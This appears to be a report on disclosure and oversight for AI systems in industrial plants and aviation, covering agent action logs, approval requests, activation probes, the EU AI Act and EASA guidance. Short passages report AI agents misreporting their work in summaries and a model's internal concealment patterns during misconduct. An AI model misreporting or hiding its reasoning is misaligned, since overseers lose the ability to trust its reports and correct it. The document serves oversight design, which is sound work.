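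A system card describes the model, but the operator works with an agent that the plant or its supplier built from that model by choosing instructions, tools and permissions. A system card therefore can't show how often the agent misreads the plant's maintenance records, or whether it can change a compressor's speed without asking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the training data in general terms, as text and images filtered for quality and safety, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the model has seen the manual for her machine. The card can help a plant choose or reject a model, but the plant still has to test the finished agent.

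### Action logs and approval requests

An agent's own summary is a poor record of what it did. *why do models task game* describes agents that misreport their work although nothing in their reasoning suggests a plan to deceive. The reasoning may contain only a note that the agent will now summarise what it has done. It is unclear whether the misreporting reflects an intention or a habit, but either way it misleads an operator who reads only the summary.

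The log should therefore come from software that the agent can't edit. It should record times and versions, as for any AI system. It should also record every instruction the agent received, including text in documents it opened, and every tool call, with the exact values sent and the full result. It should keep failed attempts, and show files and settings before and after each change. If the agent queried only two vibration sensors but reports that it tested all three, the operator can then see the discrepancy. The log should also include the agent's written reasoning, marked as the agent's account so that nobody mistakes it for a record of events.

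An approval request has to let the operator judge an action before it happens. For the proposed change of speed, it might contain:

| Item | Example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Reduce compressor 3 from 100% to 80% speed at 15:00 | Check the machine, the value and the time |
| Evidence | Vibration up from 4 to 8 mm/s since 13:50 | Compare it with the gauge |
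| Expected result | Vibration below 6 mm/s by 15:10 | See whether the plan is working |
| Side effects | Gas flow falls by about a fifth. Full speed can be restored in two minutes. | Decide whether the plant can accept this |
| Gaps | Oil-pressure sensor offline. June maintenance record missing. | Send someone to look, or wait |
| Past record | 31 of 40 diagnoses of this kind were right | Decide whether to get a second opinion |
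| If nobody answers | No change. The request expires at 15:10. | See how long she has |

Ordinary software should fill in the readings, the past record and the exact command in each approval request, since an agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe it wrongly. The software should carry out only the command shown to the operator. The agent must ask again if it later changes the command, for example to 70%, or if the readings change. A request to "optimise compressor 3" gives the operator nothing to check and leaves the agent free to do almost anything.

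An agent also has to limit its requests for approval. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?*, an announcement of new research, notes that agents work so quickly and produce so much that people struggle to check the output or intervene in time, and that fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust can affect their judgement. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the operator spends almost seven hours reviewing them. It makes more sense to ask her about the handful that are expensive or hard to undo, and to have someone check a random sample of the rest afterwards. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

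### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with a concept, such as deception or doubt. One method is to record the numbers while the language model processes many texts labelled as deceptive or honest, then train a small additive model, called a *probe*, to tell the two apart. The probe can then score every step of a new task, whatever the language model writes.

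Monitoring a model's internal activity could help when its written reasoning leaves something out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests that monitors may need access to internal activity to catch the 11.8% of cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Anthropic examined internal activity in its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, internal patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during some episodes of misconduct while the written reasoning looked innocuous.

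However, an active pattern does not prove an intention. A pattern for concealment might also respond to text about a hidden defect in a bearing, and, as with any concept found inside a network, the model may not have used it. Only people with access to the model's internals can run a probe, usually the developer or a company that runs an openly published model on its own computers.

The operator would most likely receive the result as a warning. If few tasks involve deception, most of these warnings could be false, like most of the compressor's alarms, so she would need to know what share are real.

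## What do laws and standards require to be disclosed?

No major law or standard requires suppliers to tell the person supervising an AI system all four things she needs to know: the system's logic, its accuracy, its confidence in each output, and whether she can trust the output now. The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for disclosing accuracy but lenient ones for disclosing logic. European aviation guidance has detailed objectives for explanations and warnings, but none for suppliers to give pilots an accuracy figure.

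The table compares the Act with four non-binding texts: the objectives EASA published in 2024; the 2025 guidance for industrial plants from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners; the US FDA's guidance on medical devices; and NIST's four principles of explainable AI.

| Text | Who gets the information | Logic | Accuracy | Confidence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organisation using the system, and through it the overseer | Only "where applicable" | Required, with the circumstances that affect it | Not mentioned | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and stop the system |
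| Aviation objectives | Pilots, controllers and other end users | Required for outputs that need explaining | No figure required | The system computes it and shows it as needed | Timely warning of unsafe conditions |
| Industrial guidance | The company running the plant | Open question whether the tools are adequate | Expected false alarms and missed faults | Staff check outputs against other evidence | Known failure states, and monitoring for drift |
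| FDA guidance | Doctors, patients and hospitals | When available | Recommended | Uncertainty of the test figures | Known limitations, and how to monitor performance |
| NIST principles | Whoever uses the explanation | Reasons for outputs, correctly stated | Not covered | The system answers only if sufficiently confident | The system works only in the conditions it was designed for |

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

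The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in critical infrastructure and medical devices. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 13, as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to supply instructions for use with each high-risk system. The instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If the compressor model's supplier knows that start-ups affect accuracy, it would have to say that the tests covered only steady load.

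The article doesn't specify which metrics to use, and it doesn't mention base rates or predictive values. A supplier could report that its model is 98% accurate and leave out that only 9% of its alarms are real. That omission would be hard to defend, because the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A plant that wants base rates or predictive values should ask for them in the contract.

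The duty to explain outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The supplier of an opaque model could argue that its model has no such ability to describe. The same words limit the duty to help deployers interpret the output. Article 13 still requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't specify how much transparency is enough or mention confidence in a single output.

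Providers must also describe any changes to the system that they planned before its initial assessment and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read its logs. With this information, a plant can tell when an old accuracy figure may no longer apply.

Under Article 13, the information goes to the deployer, which is usually the operator's employer. Article 14 deals with the people who do the overseeing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

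| What overseers must be able to do | Example for the compressor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that scores run high after a start, and notice a stuck sensor |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Check an alarm even after a run of correct ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.80 is not an 80% chance of a fault |
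| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keep the machine running despite the alarm |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch to the conventional protection circuit |

These abilities closely match what an operator needs. But Article 14 describes a result without listing the information that would produce it, and the provider can leave some of the measures to the deployer. If the supplier's instructions call for the plant to train its staff to recognise stuck sensors, the operator depends on the plant for that training.

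Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an explicit right to an explanation to people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions, not to the system's operators. Affected people can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, and it arises only after the decision.

### When the duties start

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Most of these systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline a few days before that date. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or employment, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

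Some systems may never have to comply. If a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not materially change. An operator could therefore start work in 2029 with a newly bought system that has no Article 13 instructions.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. The one most relevant to operators is prEN 18229-1, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means and defend that decision. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under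 the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes specific checks for the Act's requirements and attributes uneven readiness among member states partly to the scarcity of such checks.

How the new rules affect the compressor depends partly on how the plant buys the model. If the manufacturer builds it into the compressor, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies instead of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission still has to add AI requirements to that regulation, so it is not yet clear what the manufacturer will have to disclose. If the plant buys the model separately and uses it as a safety component in supplying gas, the Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027.

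An alarm that only gives advice may fall outside the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, the new regulation makes clear that AI functions that only assist users are not automatically high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. A supplier could argue this for the compressor alarm, but it would have to explain why missing a fault in a machine full of pressurised gas would not put anyone in danger.

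### Aviation: levels of AI

EASA bases its demands on how much authority the AI has. Its 2024 concept paper divides systems into three levels with two parts each:

| Level | Who decides | EASA's example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The human | A display that points out other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B: assistance | The human, with advice from the AI | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to make the decision |
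| 2A: cooperation | The AI can act on set tasks under human oversight | Configuring the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the AI decides and does |
| 2B: collaboration | Both, working towards a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A: supervised automation | The AI, but a human can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
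| 3B: full automation | The AI alone | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

An EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision. Under this scheme, a compressor alarm that gives advice is Level 1B, an automatic shutdown that an operator watches and can override is Level 2A, and an unmanned site with a remote supervisor is Level 3A.

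The need for explanation rises with the AI's authority up to Level 3A and disappears at 3B. This pattern is reasonable for explanations of logic, but less so for explanations of reliability. A pilot needs to know how often a Level 1A display misses an aircraft, even though the display makes no decisions.

### Aviation: what an explanation has to do

EASA divides explainability into two kinds by who needs it. *Development explainability* (objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09) is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. *Operational explainability* (objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19) is for pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and other end users.

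The development part contains the objectives for computing confidence and checking operating conditions. The system must be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. It must also check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in range and in distribution, and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. It must record the results of these checks, and the developer must provide a way to reconstruct afterwards what the system and its user did. On an aircraft, the recording must survive a crash.

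The operational objectives start with content. Developers should decide for each output whether it needs an explanation (EXP-10) and present any explanation clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The explanation should help the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12), a stricter test than asking whether she understands it or likes it. EASA suggests that it might include:

- the goal of the action
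- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the steps or weights that led to the output
- the circumstances the system took into account
- any trade-off it made, for instance between cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Data sources matter because two pilots can disagree just from using different weather data. The list is optional and contains no accuracy figure, probably because the authority assesses performance before it approves the system, so pilots can rely on that judgement. But pilots can't tell from the approval how many of the system's warnings will be false.

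Under objective EXP-13, developers should match the amount of detail in an explanation to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users should be able to choose how much detail they see if the display can be customised. EASA notes that developers have to find a balance, because long explanations take effort to read and short ones can leave users without enough understanding.

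A system's reliability in the current conditions would be a better guide to how much detail an explanation needs than the user's trust in the system. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may ask for more. But a user who trusts the system too much is most likely to miss its errors, and a shorter explanation gives her even less to check.

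Under EXP-15 and EXP-16, developers should decide when explanations appear, and users should be able to ask for more. EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability (*latent explainability*), because they can use this knowledge later to interpret what the system does. The 737 MAX pilots had no such knowledge of MCAS.

During operation, the system should inform the crew before it does anything that affects the flight. For example, the crew needs to know before the system lowers the landing gear, because the aircraft will handle differently. The system can give information about long-term strategy while it is acting. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until afterwards, which is consistent with the experiments where people with only seconds to decide gained little from extra detail.

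Under EXP-17, developers should ensure that the explanation is valid. This comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but EASA describes no way of meeting it, although it offers a page or more of advice on content and timing. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026), which concerns AI agents that direct simulated air traffic over the UK, shows how developers might interpret it. The agents show their plans in a form controllers know and can also explain them in words. People check these explanations when they assess the agents' planning skills. An experienced controller can tell whether a plan makes sense and whether the agent follows it, but not whether the stated reasons produced the plan, so the assessment should be combined with researchers' tests of faithfulness.

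The last two objectives concern integrity. Training and instructions should include procedures for when the system leaves its tested conditions or its confidence drops (EXP-18). Users should also get information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action (EXP-19). Unlike the rules for satellite navigation, these objectives set no general limits on the time to alert or on missed warnings. Limits that suit every use of AI in aviation would be hard to set, so each developer has to propose and justify its own.

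### From aviation guidance to aviation rules

EASA took the first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Articles 13 and 14. Aviation has its own safety law, so the Act's requirements will apply to most aircraft systems through EASA's rules.

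According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name the 2024 concept paper as its basis. The ten operational objectives are therefore a good guide to what developers may eventually have to do, although the final wording could differ.

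In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA mentions two limits that reduce what an operator has to know. First, safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. Developers have to train them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process, so the system a pilot uses doesn't change between versions. Second, EASA will limit how critical the first AI systems can be. The 2024 paper excludes machine learning from software and hardware at the two highest levels of aircraft design assurance, which cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

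Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Developers are already building systems for the cockpit. One finalist in an EASA competition, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says crews can trace its reasoning and that the pilot still decides, which would make it a Level 1B system.

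In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person responsible may be somewhere else while the system is operating, or there may be no such person. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

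mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, says that it keeps the split between operational and development explainability and adds two forms of oversight. In *remote oversight*, a person steps in only when the system alerts her. In *delegated oversight*, a separate technical system does the watching in her place. According to the essay, EASA designed both to meet Article 14.

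In remote oversight, the alert is the most important thing the overseer receives, because without one she has no reason to look at the system, however good its explanations are. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. EASA could argue that people oversee the system through the machine that monitors it, but they would then need to know how reliable that machine is.

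### Industry, medicine and voluntary principles

Security agencies from seven countries contributed to the guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC. It warns that companies may need an audit trail of AI decisions to comply with regulations, even where this is difficult to produce. It also says that staff who can't tell how a model reached its output take longer to diagnose and correct errors, but it leaves open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

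The guidance can't oblige a supplier to disclose anything. A plant can make it binding by writing its points into the purchase contract before signing, when the plant has the most influence. For example, the contract could require the supplier to provide a list of failure states, the expected number of false alarms and missed faults, and advance notice of updates.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, a qualification similar to the one in the AI Act. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that device labelling describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its performance and its known limitations. The guidance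 includes an example of a model card. A hospital could use such a label to compare its own patients with the patients used to test the model, which Epic's AUC alone did not allow.

American law also gives some suppliers a reason to show their software's logic. Under a 2016 act, certain software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals can't qualify for this exemption. The exemption assumes that doctors who can check the reasoning will catch mistakes, but the experiments on explanations give only limited support for this, because people often accept a wrong answer even when they can see the reasons for it.

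The 2021 NIST report by Phillips and colleagues is the broadest of these texts and sets out four principles. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle, *knowledge limits*, is that a system should work only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. For example, a program that identifies birds should not name a species when someone shows it an apple.

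The knowledge-limits principle makes NIST's list more useful to operators than one about explanations alone. But a system can follow all four principles and still be wrong too often, because none of them sets an accuracy level or requires one to be disclosed. The principles are voluntary, and so is the ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability, which covers the whole life cycle of AI systems. Both give buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary, but buyers still have to specify what they want to know.

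### Does the overseer have the time, skill and authority?

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make it seem acceptable to use faulty systems. He wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

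In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the FDA said that software advising doctors on urgent decisions could not be exempt from medical device regulation, because the doctors would not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This seems right, because the supplier then has to show the regulator that the software is safe instead of leaving the doctor to check it.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The new regulation weakened a related rule that required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to Cooley, the Commission and member states now have to support and facilitate such training, which reduces what each organisation has to prove. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the ability to run equipment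 without it.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a system, but this authority may not be enough. An operator whose manager complains about every unnecessary $20,000 shutdown may hesitate to use it. If she then makes the wrong decision, she may be blamed for a system she could not realistically control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

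In one case, the Act requires more than one overseer. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, before a deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate, although their mistakes can be especially serious.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical situations. It says in the Halldale article that systems whose inputs and reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for aviation, and warns that a system may produce a fabricated answer outside its tested conditions without alerting the pilot. EASA replies in the same article that its proposal addresses behaviour outside those conditions, and that explanations and human-centred design should help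 operators understand a system's limitations and step in safely. The two still disagree about authority, because EASA's Level 2 allows an AI to act under human oversight.

EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes a rule for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should have to meet a standard that matches the risk.

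Under the same rule, a plant would require much stronger evidence for a model that stops the compressor by itself than for one whose alarms a technician always checks first. The plant would still need evidence about the faults the second model misses, because nobody checks the machine when no alarm sounds.
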